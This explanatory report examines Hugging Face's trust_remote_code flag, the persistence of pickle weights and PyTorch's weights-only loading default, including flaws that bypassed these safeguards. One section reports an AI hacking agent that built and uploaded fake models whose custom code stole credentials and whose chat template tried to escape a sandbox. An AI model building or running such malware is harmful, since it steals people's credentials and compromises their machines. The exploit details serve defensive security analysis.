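A kappa of 0.50, usually called moderate agreement, means that two people agreed on 75% of the items if chance alone would make them agree half the time. A more experienced colleague settled the disagreements, but another pair of readers might have chosen a noticeably different set of items. The kappa covers only the choice of items, because Siddiq and colleagues developed the themes together in weekly meetings and report no agreement score for them.

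They sorted the items into six themes:

| Theme | What developers describe |
|---|---|
| Compatibility | Tools that don't pass the flag on; hosting services that restrict custom code; conflicts between library versions |
| Official support | Requests to add a model's code to the library; updates that break working programs |
| Avoiding custom code | Benchmarks that forbid the flag; attempts to load the model another way |
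| Misconceptions | Wrong ideas about what the flag does |
| Security and trust | Fear of malicious code; uncertainty about which files run and what contains them |
| Usability and documentation | Misleading errors; missing examples; confusion about where to set the flag |

The themes in the first, second and last rows are mostly about getting a model to work. A typical example is *When I load model*, a post on the forum of LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to documents. The user had set the flag in the model's options but was still asked whether to run the code. The flag may have been missing from the tokenizer's separate options, which the user had commented out. A developer in this position is trying to stop the prompt and may no longer be considering whether the code is safe.

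Some developers believed that the flag only lets the library load metadata, or descriptive information about the model. The older error message may have encouraged this belief because it was worded as a request for permission to "execute the configuration file". A configuration file sounds like a list of settings, but for DeepSeek-R1 it is a Python program.

Others confused the flag with pinning a revision, which does not give permission to run code. Pinning may also cover less than the user expects, because a model's configuration can refer to code in a second repository. Unless the user pins that code separately with the `code_revision` setting, the library takes the newest version of it, even though the model itself stays fixed.

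Some developers refuse to use the flag. Siddiq and colleagues found people who avoided it by copying a repository and editing its files, or by changing the library's own code. This can be safer if the developer reads the code, but it leaves them with a private copy to maintain. Others ask for a way around the flag and get an answer they can't easily use. Calvinnncy97 asked for one in *Is there no way I can use trust_remote_code=False?*, about a model on the hub, and the only reply was a suggestion to add support for the model to transformers.

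Adding a model's code to the transformers library removes the need for the flag. Users in the forum thread *How to avoid `trust_remote_code=True` for my models* needed it for Microsoft's Phi-3 language model until version 4.40 of the library included the model's code. But most people who want to try a new model can't wait for a release that supports it.

The 612 items can't show how common these attitudes are among users. About 85% are GitHub issues and pull requests, so they come largely from people who report bugs or maintain software. Users who copy a line containing the flag and load the model without trouble have no reason to post.

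### How the flag spreads into tools

Transformers doesn't save a yes typed at its remote code prompt, but a flag set in a script applies every time anyone runs the script. Unless the script pins a revision, the flag also applies to any code the publisher uploads later.

Developers have a strong reason to leave the flag on permanently in automated systems. In the Phi-3 thread, a user was running a related model, Phi-3 Vision, on a web server that sometimes restarted by itself. Nobody was at the terminal to answer the prompt about running remote code, so the whole service shut down. Refusing by default was secure, but the user asked how to bypass the prompt to keep the service running.

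The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, switched on the flag by default in a script that runs a model in its original format. One reason given in the commit, *model-conversion : add trust_remote_code for orig model run*, was to avoid the confirmation prompt. Bevenius wrote in the commit message that the new default "seems like a safe choice" because users have to fetch the model themselves before running the script. But users can choose and fetch a model without reading the code in its repository, and they no longer see a prompt reminding them that the code is there.

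In other tools, the flag becomes a setting for a whole server. The company behind Weaviate, a database for AI applications, added a `TRUST_REMOTE_CODE` environment variable to a container that runs models. The person who announced it in the forum thread *How to use 'trust_remote_code=True' in case of locally downloaded gated model* also reminded readers to use it cautiously. People who deploy the container see that reminder only if they find the thread, and those who later send text to the model don't see it.

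A server tool for Apple computers had no way to pass the flag, so a user in the discussion *trust_remote_code=True?* had to edit the tool's code. A quick edit like this can easily switch on the flag for every model the server loads, including ones that don't need it.

NVIDIA took a more selective approach in a tool for converting models. According to *bridge.models.hf_pretrained.utils*, the user's explicit choice takes precedence. Without one, the tool checks a built-in list of publishers that NVIDIA treats as safe, such as `google`, `meta-llama` and `deepseek-ai`. This would stop a malicious copy from an unknown account, but it wouldn't help if an attacker took over a listed account.

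The flag also appears where it has no function. In *Unused `trust_remote_code` arg*, michaelfeil noticed that the instructions on a model page included the flag although the repository had no custom code, and the reply confirmed that it could be removed. The flag was harmless while the repository had no custom code, but anyone who had copied it into a program would also run any Python file that the publisher, or someone who had stolen the publisher's password, added later.

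### An attack that depended on the flag

On 24 November 2026, JFrog described Hugging Face repositories that stole credentials through custom code. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account had published a fake model called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` the same day. If a user loaded it with the remote code flag on, the attacker's Python ran before the library read any weights. The code collected passwords and access keys from the machine's settings and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face.

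The first model also carried the malicious code in two pickle files, and its chat template was written to escape the restricted engine that runs it. PyTorch's weights-only loading blocks the pickles by default, and transformers blocks the template attack. For someone using current versions of both libraries, the attack's success therefore depended on whether they switched on the remote code flag.

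JFrog concluded that an AI agent built for hacking had written and uploaded the models. The agent tested the first one on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload, which published its access key and database password. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model, `mistral-7b-utterance`, which had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it because it contained no pickle file to scan. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the attack had reached a real victim.

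A well-informed user might have been suspicious of both names, because Transformers already contains the code for ordinary Llama and Mistral models, and they load without the flag in Hugging Face's loading guide. A fine-tuned version should rarely need custom code, but this isn't in the library's message.

### Flaws that bypassed the flag

Several flaws in Hugging Face's libraries let code run even when users had left the flag off. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported that the security company Pluto Security disclosed one in transformers on 4 June 2026. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* explains that an entry in a model's configuration file could make the library download and run code from another repository without asking or warning the user, even with `trust_remote_code=False`.

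The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, but only on machines that also had an optional package called `kernels`, which supplies faster code for some of a model's calculations. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the affected versions in the six months before the fix. `kernels` had about 1.7 million downloads over the same period. Download counts are a poor measure of how many machines have a package, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly, but the gap suggests that most installations weren't exposed. Pluto Security argues that the exposed ones were often valuable, such as company servers with powerful graphics processors.

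Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0, released within ten days of the report. That version ignores the dangerous entry and requires the flag for any `kernels` code from outside one official organisation. Hugging Face mentioned a "security vulnerability" among routine repairs in the release notes, and the public record of the flaw appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, affected versions still accounted for about 23% of weekly downloads.

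A second flaw in transformers let a malicious repository turn on `trust_remote_code` even when the user had refused it. According to *CVE-2026-5241*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, version 5.2.0 could take the flag's value from the model's own configuration when it loaded LightGlue, a model for matching images.

Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, found that the diffusers flaws arose because the library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another, using different rules. An attacker could hide a Python file from the check and still have the library run it. An attacker could also change a repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two steps, which might occasionally succeed against a frequently downloaded model. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) covers related cases, in which the code came from a second repository or a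 folder on the user's disk.

Hugging Face fixed these flaws in diffusers 0.38.0 by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, dates the release to 1 May, almost three months before Zafran published the details. In transformers, code that changes how a model generates text used to run from a local folder without permission, until Hugging Face's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* made it subject to the flag.

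Leaving the flag off is still worthwhile, because it stops the ordinary attack, which depends on the user agreeing to run a repository's code. It works best with an up-to-date library, although the library has continued to need fixes. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes a flaw that lasted until version 5.16.1, in which transformers downloaded custom code and stored it on the user's disk before asking for consent.

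Zaban and Shani also found a timing gap in transformers that affects people who have switched on the flag. The publisher, or someone using the publisher's account, can replace the code after the library has read the configuration but before it fetches the Python files. The library then prints a warning about the new files, advising users to "double-check they do not contain any added malicious code", and runs them anyway.

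## Why publishers keep uploading pickle files

Users control the remote code flag, but they can load safetensors weights from a repository only if its publisher provides them. Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022, and pickle is now fairly uncommon in new popular repositories. It remains common in older ones, partly because publishers who add a safetensors file seldom delete the pickle.

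### How common pickle files still are

Estimates of how far safetensors has replaced pickle differ widely because researchers have counted different things.

Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025, identifying the model formats from file extensions. In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained a pickle file, and 21% had their models only in pickle. (A count of 4,553 pickle-only repositories elsewhere in the study implies 27%, perhaps because that count includes some repositories that also have other formats.) Twenty-nine of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle.

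Repositories containing pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, but this figure overstates how often people open pickle files. About 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also had a safetensors version, which the transformers library loads by default. The other 400 million or so came from pickle-only repositories.

Kellas and colleagues stress that downloads of pickle models are increasing. But the hub was also growing quickly, so pickle downloads could rise even while pickle's share fell. Only 2,296 repositories reached 1,000 monthly downloads at the first measurement.

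Qin and colleagues studied popular repositories dating from July 2025 or later and found pickle files in 929 of 10,023, or 9.3%. They also checked whether files with suspicious extensions were really pickles, and excluded 580 of 10,125. That correction is probably far too small to explain the gap between their 9.3% and the earlier study's 44.9%. The main difference is the age of the repositories, since many in the earlier study date from before safetensors existed.

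The two figures are therefore compatible. Suppose every repository from March 2025 kept its files and its popularity, and the newer repositories joined them. The share containing pickle would then be

$$\frac{0.449 \times 16{,}661 + 929}{16{,}661 + 10{,}023} \approx 32\%$$

Pickle's share would fall by 13 percentage points even if no one deleted an old file. The true figure will differ because models gain and lose popularity and the calculation omits repositories created between the two studies.

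Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) counted files instead of repositories in an earlier study, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*. They examined 22,834 model files from 4,023 of the most downloaded repositories in March 2024. They classed 59% as unsafe, but that figure includes files in NumPy and ONNX, two formats that don't normally use pickle. Pickle-based files made up about 38% of the total and safetensors files 41%. A large model can consist of dozens of files, so a few big repositories can shift these percentages.

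Siddiq and colleagues write that only 6.6% of models have adopted safetensors, which is the hardest figure to reconcile with the others. They cite Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025). *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* analysed the metadata of 1.86 million models, which includes the library each model uses, and safetensors can be listed as a library. The 6.6% may therefore be the share of models that list safetensors as their library, which would exclude models that are stored in safetensors but list transformers instead.

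The 6.6% figure is also hard to reconcile with other counts. It would mean that about 123,000 of the 1.86 million models use safetensors, but *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) reports over 700,000, which would be about 38%.

Some repositories contain no model file, so a file format's share of all models is also lower than its share of models with stored weights. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning From the Best* that half of the repositories at least six months old were smaller than 300 megabytes, and that repositories without model files were often small.

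| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues, 2024 | Model files in heavily downloaded repositories, March 2024 | 41% safetensors, 38% pickle-based |
| Kellas and colleagues | Repositories of any age with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, March 2025 | 44.9% contain pickle |
| Qin and colleagues | Repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, created July 2025 to June 2026 | 9.3% contain pickle |
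| Siddiq and colleagues, citing Laufer and colleagues | All models, possibly by library tag | 6.6% safetensors |

Many publishers release language models as GGUF files, so some of pickle's decline is due to that format rather than to safetensors.

Less popular models may also differ in file format. In February 2026, Wu and colleagues compared the most downloaded tenth of 66,909 models with the bottom 80%. Safetensors was more common in the top group, with a Cramér's V of 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is usually considered a small effect. Even a small V can reflect a sizeable difference when one group is much larger than the other. In the same study, a V of 0.113 corresponds to a gap of 16 percentage points in the share of quantized models, which are compressed to use less memory.

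Wu and colleagues also excluded models with fewer than two likes, which removed 93% of those that had passed their earlier filters. Pickle has clearly declined among popular new models, but no comparable measurement exists for the many models that few people download.

### The automatic converter

Hugging Face offers a tool that converts PyTorch weights to safetensors. Anyone can run it on a public repository, even one they don't own. The tool creates a `model.safetensors` file and opens a pull request to add it, which the repository's owner can merge, close or ignore. Many publishers may therefore receive pull requests they never asked for.

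In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) studied how older repositories changed after safetensors appeared. In August 2024 they selected 1,032 repositories that had been created before September 2022, had been modified in 2024, and contained at least one model file. They then went through each repository's history and identified the formats from the files' contents.

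Of 4,889 commits that touched model files, 418 added safetensors. The first three came six days after the format's release, all from one person who had contributed to the safetensors project and belonged to the organisations whose models they converted. Over the whole period, 95.7% of the 418 merged a proposal from the converter, so publishers rarely made the new file themselves.

These repositories aren't typical of old repositories, because merging a proposal counts as a modification. A dormant repository entered the sample even if its owner did nothing in 2024 except merge a proposal, while a similar one whose owner ignored the proposal stayed out. The sample therefore probably overstates how many old repositories adopted safetensors, and perhaps also how much of the adoption came through the converter. The converter also accounted for 131 conversions on 27 March 2024 alone, so the 418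 commits may reflect far fewer separate decisions.

Casey and colleagues also collected 43,596 of the converter's proposals from across the hub. Owners had merged 13.9% and left 83.5% open. They had merged 30.6% of the proposals from 2024, compared with 12.7% of those from 2023. Among proposals from Hugging Face's own staff, 93% were merged, while 84.3% of those from other people were still open.

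The study suggests that proposals may remain open because developers distrust the format or the tool, but the owners may instead have stopped maintaining their models or never seen the notifications. Staff may also have been converting models that they or their colleagues controlled, which would make merging easier whatever they thought of the tool.

### Why a leftover pickle file matters

Adding a safetensors file doesn't remove the pickle. Of the repositories that had used the converter, 394 (98.7%) still had their old PyTorch files.

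When a repository has both a pickle file and a safetensors file, current versions of transformers normally ignore the pickle. But scripts that request `pytorch_model.bin` by name still open it, as do tools that don't support safetensors. An attacker who takes over the publisher's account can replace the pickle and leave the safetensors file unchanged. Most users would notice nothing, but those with older scripts or tools that load the pickle would run the attacker's code.

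Keeping both files can also cause ordinary mistakes. Casey and colleagues give the example of a publisher who updates the weights in the PyTorch file but forgets the safetensors one. Two users of the same repository would then get different results, depending on which file their software loaded. Casey and colleagues advise publishers to delete the old files.

Deleting a pickle file breaks programs that still depend on it, and their users may complain to the publisher. Leaving the file up usually causes no visible trouble. Deletion also leaves the file in the repository's version history, so anyone who has pinned an earlier revision can still download it.

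Some leftover pickles contain no weights. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a pickle file of training settings, such as the learning rate. Users normally don't need this file to run the model. A count of repositories that contain pickle includes repositories like these even if all their weights are in safetensors.

### Reasons for not converting

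Most publishers who leave a proposal open don't explain why. Among more than 43,000 proposals, Casey and colleagues found 27 with at least two comments from people. The reasons in those threads are informative, but they come from the few publishers who cared enough to reply.

Developers' main concern was whether the converted file worked. Some reported that it was corrupt and crashed when loaded, that the tool had made the wrong files, or that the model performed worse. One said the converted version kept producing the normal model's output instead of the refined model's.

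Weights that a model uses in two places can cause trouble in safetensors. A language model may use the same table of numbers to read words and to produce them. PyTorch can save the table once and record that both parts share it. Safetensors doesn't store that link, so the loading software has to restore it, or part of the model may have the wrong weights. In a thread on one of Hugging Face's own repositories, developers discussed automating the check that a converted model still gives the same results. They confirmed that the existing tool checked the code for running the model, but not the model's hidden states, which are the numbers passed between layers.

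Casey and colleagues suggest that safetensors may sometimes damage a model, but they base this on developers' posts, not tests of the files. The format is designed to store the same numbers, so a fault in the conversion or loading software is a more likely explanation. The distinction hardly matters to publishers, because their users would blame the model either way.

The converter was also a security risk because it has to open a pickle file to read the weights, and it did so with PyTorch's `torch.load`. In February 2024, HiddenLayer described how an attacker could use a malicious model to hijack the conversion service. Casey and colleagues suspect that the burst of conversions on 27 March followed the release of a repaired version, but they found no direct evidence.

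Some publishers need to store things that safetensors can't hold. Casey and colleagues noted in their 2024 study that PyTorch's format can save a model's architecture and training state along with its weights. The training state includes the progress of the optimiser (the program that adjusts the weights), so someone else can resume training where the publisher stopped. Saving everything in one pickle is easier than keeping a separate file for the training state. Some models also contain custom objects. In the 2025 study, one software project turned off safe saving because its model didn't support safetensors.

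Publishers also keep pickle for compatibility. A company that has built its systems around `torch.save` would have to change and test working software to adopt a new file format. Kellas and colleagues point to developers' familiarity with PyTorch and to problems in converting models between formats. They expect pickle, safetensors and GGUF to coexist, since each suits different needs.

Siddiq and colleagues add that publishers lack incentives to change. Publishers have to convert the files and deal with any complaints, while users get most of the security benefit. Publishers also know their own files are harmless, so the danger of pickle can seem like somebody else's problem.

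### What large publishers release

Large companies often use safetensors for their best-known language models, including Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. *CryptoTensors* (2025) reports that many leading models now use it by default. However, Meta provides the Llama 3.1 weights in both safetensors and pickle formats.

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues counted over 500 pickle-only models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel among popular repositories. Qin and colleagues found pickle files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM in repositories less than a year old. The most popular of these repositories, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

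This evidence shows which formats companies use, but not whether they have written rules about them. Meta uses safetensors for Llama 4 but had pickle-only models elsewhere, which suggests that the choice of format depends on the team or the kind of model. A company-wide rule might therefore change more repositories than persuading publishers one at a time.

### Speed and defaults

Safety may not be the main reason publishers and users switched to safetensors. In one of the converter's threads, someone asked why anyone should bother with the format. A developer replied that the point was "not so much in the 'precaution'" and that the files loaded much faster into WebUI, a program for running models.

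Siddiq and colleagues write that some developers have resisted safetensors because they assume it performs worse, although it loads at least as fast as the alternatives. The header of a safetensors file gives each block's position, so a program can load only the blocks it needs. According to *CryptoTensors*, this can greatly reduce the memory a large model takes up during loading.

One comment can't show how many people care more about speed than safety. Casey and colleagues also analysed 418 posts, pull requests and discussions about safetensors, and found developers interested in both. They selected these by similarity to a search phrase about the format, so publishers who had never thought about safetensors were unlikely to appear.

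The evidence that defaults affect which format publishers use is indirect but comes from more repositories. In the older repositories, most of the commits that added safetensors without the converter came after November 2023, more than a year after the format's release. A change in the saving software's default format would explain this timing, though Casey and colleagues don't test this.

Publishers also upload other things their tools create. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30% of models derived from another model had a description containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Tools may also generate the pickled training arguments in fine-tuned models. Someone who uploads a whole output folder may not know that it contains a pickle.

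Defaults have therefore probably moved more repositories to safetensors than publishers' worries about malware have. Safety still mattered, because Hugging Face created safetensors to prevent attacks and then built it into its tools. There is little sign that scan labels contributed. The reasons Casey and colleagues report for adopting the format include security and speed, but not a warning from Hugging Face's scanner.

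Researchers could test the effect of defaults more directly by grouping new repositories by the software that saved the weights. If defaults decide the format, pickle should be rare where the software saves safetensors automatically and common where the publisher has to choose safetensors. Comparing models of the same type would help rule out technical needs as the cause.

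## What happened when libraries made safe loading the default

A change to a library's default is the closest thing to an experiment on how people load models. After PyTorch switched to weights-only loading, programs that had never specified a loading mode got the safer one at their next upgrade, whether or not anyone had read a label. Developers chose when to upgrade and weren't randomly assigned to the old or new default, so this wasn't a true experiment, but their responses are visible in public code.

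### PyTorch's new default

PyTorch (2025) released version 2.6 on 29 January 2025 and described the new default as a security improvement that breaks compatibility with older code. Kellas and colleagues date the version to November 2024, when the developers made the change in their daily test builds.

PyTorch had offered weights-only loading as an option since November 2022. From version 2.4, it displayed a warning when a program relied on the old default, but the warning didn't always reach someone who could act on it. In the forum thread *Warning*, a user of LibreTranslate, a translation server, reported that it appeared in the server's log at every translation. The loading call was in Stanza, a language-analysis library that LibreTranslate uses, so the person reading the log would have had to change somebody else's code.

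Announcing the change in *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki called the old default "inherently unsafe" and cited a case in which a ByteDance intern had reportedly planted malicious code in model files to attack the company's training runs. According to the announcement, files of plain weights should load as before, files containing a whole model object would fail, and files with other kinds of objects would need additions to the allowlist.

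When a pickle instruction refers to a function, the restricted loader looks up the name in its allowlist. If the name isn't there, loading stops before the function can run. The loader also lets a file put data only into PyTorch tensors, ordered dictionaries and objects whose types are on the allowlist.

When the loader refuses a file, the user sees an error that begins "Weights only load failed" and lists two fixes. Setting `weights_only=False` "will likely succeed" but can let the file run any code. Adding the blocked function to the allowlist keeps the restriction in place.

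This error is more informative than the remote code prompt in transformers, because it names the function that the loader blocked. A user who sees the name of a function that runs operating system commands has a good reason to stop. But the unsafe fix comes first in the message and takes one edit, while using the allowlist can take several attempts, since each error may reveal another missing function. PyTorch provides a tool that lists the missing functions in advance, but it can miss types that the file builds during loading. With some files from the numerical library NumPy, a user can allow everything on the list and still get an error.

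There are several ways to change the loader's behaviour:

| Setting | Effect | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| `weights_only=False` | Any function in the file can run | One loading call |
| `safe_globals([...])` | Adds chosen functions to the allowlist | One block of code |
| `add_safe_globals([...])` | Adds chosen functions to the allowlist | The rest of the program, unless it clears the list |
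| `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` | Restores the old default | Every call that doesn't set `weights_only` itself |
| `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` | Turns the restriction on | Every call, including those with `weights_only=False` |

The last two are environment variables, which the person running a program can set without editing its code.

PyTorch's documentation recommends `weights_only=False` for old files that contain a whole model object, so people who follow the official advice load these files without restriction.

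### How many models the loader rejects

Kellas and colleagues tested how often the new default would block models from loading. They took the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered their models only as pickle, and used Fickling to list the functions in each file without running the file. They then compared those functions with PyTorch's allowlist. Files from 74 repositories failed to download or couldn't be analysed, which left 1,426 repositories.

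The loader would reject at least one model in 219 of these repositories (15.4%). Those 219 had 79.6 million downloads in the last month of the study, about a fifth of the roughly 400 million for all pickle-only repositories. The other 84.6% would load under the new default without changes.

The rejected files used 36 functions that weren't on the allowlist, many of them from NumPy and transformers. PyTorch's developers could make most of these files load by adding a few dozen names to the list, but each addition would give attackers another function to call.

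The 15.4% may overstate how often a user's model fails to load, because a repository counts even if only one of its pickle files is rejected, and that file could be a leftover such as the saved training settings described earlier. The figure could also be too low, because listing functions without running the file can miss some that the loader would block. The test did not measure what users did after a refusal. They may have checked the function and allowed it, picked a different model, or switched the restriction off.

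### Libraries that turned the protection off

Users of the text-analysis library flair did not get to make that choice, because its maintainers disabled weights-only loading. The library's `SequenceTagger.load` function passes `weights_only=False` to PyTorch, overriding the safe default, so users see no error. Kellas and colleagues attribute such decisions to convenience and to pressure from users who want their models to keep working.

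The setting was still there a year after PyTorch 2.6. HiddenLayer's *Flair Vulnerability Report* (2026) describes a second flair function, `load_language_model`, that also loads files without restriction. HiddenLayer gave it a pickle containing a harmless command, and flair ran the command. The company emailed the maintainers in December 2025 and February 2026, received no reply, and published the flaw two weeks after the second email.

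A third loading function in flair doesn't use PyTorch's loader. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-76843 Detail*, two releases still contained a clustering module that opens model files with joblib, another Python loading tool, and then with pickle. An earlier record had listed the problem as fixed because the developers had dropped clustering from the documented features, but the file remained in the package. PyTorch's default applies only to `torch.load`, so it can't protect anyone who uses this module.

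Ultralytics, the company behind recent YOLO models, made a similar choice for a much larger group of users. Its library replaces PyTorch's loading function with a version that adds `weights_only=False` whenever the calling code omits the setting. According to a comment in the code, this is done to avoid warnings. In 2026 Ultralytics added a safe mode that allows only known model classes from its own library and PyTorch, but users have to turn it on with an environment variable. The company left it off by default to keep existing programs working. An ordinary YOLO user therefore still loads pickles without restriction, and does so with the kind of model that accounted for most of the false "unsafe" labels in popular repositories.

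Some smaller projects adopted the restriction and others turned it off. In March 2025, less than two months after the PyTorch release, gimdonghui (2025), in *Fix*, added `weights_only=False` to a copy of the Coqui speech library "for PyTorch 2.6+ compatibility". Another change to Coqui's code, *Load weights only in torch.load*, adopted the restriction. Packagers of OpenMMLab's core library applied a patch that turns it off. In Microsoft's onnxruntime, which runs models from many frameworks, a developer updated two scripts to request weights-only loading explicitly, citing the risk of malicious files in *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints*.

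These examples can't show which response is more common. But if a library's maintainer adds `weights_only=False`, everyone who installs the library loses the protection.

A user can restore safe loading by setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, which overrides the library's choice to turn it off. Flair's own models would then fail to load until the user allowed the functions they need. The variable may be most useful to companies that want to find out which of their programs depend on unrestricted loading.

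### What downstream code shows

The best way to measure the effect of the new default would be to count loading calls before and after version 2.6. The largest study of downstream code covers only one point in time, but it shows how developers write the calls. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026. They searched GitHub for the models' names and found 3,757 of them (22.1%), in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories.

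The most frequently mentioned model was one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The second was a classifier that labels text as positive or negative, which appeared in 449 repositories. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers widely adopt these models despite public warnings. However, they didn't compare flagged models with similar unflagged ones, or check whether developers wrote their code before the flag appeared. They also relied on the scanner's flags, and many such flags are false alarms.

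For a closer look, they selected 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files. They replaced each flagged model's name with a placeholder and turned the code into a graph of how values move between functions. An algorithm then searched the graphs for structures that occurred repeatedly. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the results into four patterns:

| Pattern | What the code does with the model's name | Where it was most frequent |
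|---|---|---|
| Direct usage | Passes it straight to a download or loading function | Transformers, 121 occurrences |
| Local propagation | Stores it in a variable first | Transformers, 115 |
| Method propagation | Passes it through a function that the project's developers wrote | Ultralytics, 5 |
| Condition-guarded propagation | Uses it only if some condition holds | Code with no identifiable framework, 34 |

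The conditions in the fourth pattern dealt with practical matters, such as whether the program had already downloaded the file, although the pattern might look like a security check. In one example, the code downloads a model and then opens it with `weights_only=False`. None of the patterns included a check of the file's hash (a fingerprint that changes if the file does), signature or origin.

Some developers may still have made such a check. The algorithm kept only the most frequent structures, so it would have dropped a check that appeared in a handful of projects. The researchers also removed text values other than the model's name before they searched. A commit hash is a text value, so a developer who had pinned the model would probably have looked the same as one who hadn't.

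Nguyen and colleagues then compared 554 loading calls with the specific flaw reported for each model, and judged that 553 lacked the relevant protection. Of these, 533 involved a flagged pickle or similar file:

- 272 used a function that the researchers classed as having no safeguard, such as `pipeline` in transformers or `YOLO` in Ultralytics.
- 261 used a function with a safeguard that the developer had either left out or disabled.

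The remaining 20 involved models that could do harm when they ran, and 16 of those were Keras calls that didn't mention `safe_mode`.

These counts treat a missing setting as an unsafe one. That was right for PyTorch before version 2.6, but `torch.load` now restricts loading when `weights_only` is not set. Keras also turns `safe_mode` on by default, as Digregorio and colleagues note. In transformers, the counts treat `from_pretrained` as unprotected unless the developer asked for safetensors, although the library picks that format by default when it is available. The `pipeline` function uses the same loading code. Many of the 553 calls may therefore be safe with current libraries.

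The study doesn't report how many of the 261 calls left the safeguard out and how many disabled it. The new default can't be judged without that breakdown, because upgrading protected developers who left the setting out but not those who wrote `weights_only=False`. The installed version also matters and often can't be determined from the loading call alone.

Nguyen and colleagues' count of 48 transformers calls with `trust_remote_code=True` is less ambiguous. The flag is off by default, so a person or tool must have written it into each call.

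Few projects pin the version of a model they load, although pinning is safer than the default of leaving the version unspecified. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 established GitHub projects that use shared models for a core function, such as answering questions or generating images. The projects had a median of 320 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). Only 47, or 12%, specified a model's version, and all 47 did so in code rather than in configuration files or documentation.

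The 12% includes projects that pinned named releases, so the share that pinned an exact commit may be lower. But some projects may not have needed to pin anything, such as those that load a standard image model through PyTorch's torchvision package, where the installed package version specifies the weights. Even so, the result suggests that most developers leave the version setting alone, much as they probably leave `weights_only` alone, which now gives them PyTorch's safer default.

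Finding out which models a project uses can also be hard. In 236 of the 401 projects (58.9%), the models' names appeared only in the source code. A team that wanted to check its models against a new security warning would have to search the code and sometimes trace a name through several files.

### The end of dataset scripts

Hugging Face went further with its datasets library, which downloads data for training and testing models. Some dataset repositories contained a Python script that fetched and arranged the data, and the library ran the script on the user's machine. Version 4.0.0, released in July 2025, removed support for these scripts, along with the `trust_remote_code` setting that had allowed them.

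Hugging Face had already turned off the online preview on its own website for datasets that use scripts because "some people were abusing it", according to its forum reply in *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. It asked publishers to remove the script and store the data in a supported format.

When PyTorch blocks a file, the user can change one setting and continue, but datasets 4.0.0 has no such setting. A user who requests CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text for training software to recognise names, gets the error "Dataset scripts are no longer supported, but found conll2003.py". The reply in the forum thread *Cannot load Conll2003* suggested using either a copy of the dataset without a script or an older version of the library.

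The copy contains only data, so the user doesn't have to trust anyone's code. Going back to an older version of the library lets scripts run again but gives up later fixes. In another thread, *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, the first suggestion was to install a version below 4.0.0, and someone replied that some users might also need an older version of Hugging Face's download library.

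The change disrupted ordinary work. In July 2025 a user reported in Hugging Face's issue tracker that one of the company's tutorials had stopped working because its dataset relied on a script. That September another user asked for a data-only version of BIGPATENT, a collection of patent documents. Someone replied in the tracker that they had proposed the conversion to the dataset's owner.

In that case, the refusal led to a request for a safer file. A "caution" label rarely does, because someone who ignores it can still load the file and has no reason to contact the publisher. Requests like this may have led many publishers to convert their datasets, but nobody seems to have counted the conversions or the downgrades. Hugging Face could estimate both from its records of the formats of popular datasets and the library versions that users' programs report when they download files.

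### Flaws in weights-only loading

The protection that PyTorch made the default had a serious flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (April 2025) reports that a malicious file could run commands even with `weights_only=True` in version 2.5.1 and earlier. PyTorch's loading function passed files in TorchScript, another PyTorch format, to a separate loader that didn't apply the allowlist. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw.

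The flaw exposed people who had turned on weights-only loading in an older version of PyTorch. Its finder pointed out in OSV's *PyTorch* advisory that users chose the setting precisely because PyTorch's documentation treated it as safe. Anyone who first got weights-only loading through the new default also got the fix, almost three months before OSV published the flaw.

Ultralytics' *Community Notice* rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and advises users to upgrade and to load weights only from official, trusted sources. The second piece of advice mattered more for someone loading a YOLO model in the usual way, because the upgrade repaired a protection that Ultralytics' library was switching off.

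Hugging Face responded by changing transformers to open pickle weights only if the user has PyTorch 2.6 or later. Safetensors files still load with older versions. This gives users a reason to upgrade even if they have never heard of the flaw. It also gives publishers a reason to offer safetensors, since some of their users can't easily upgrade PyTorch. As with datasets, users can get around the restriction by installing an older version of transformers.

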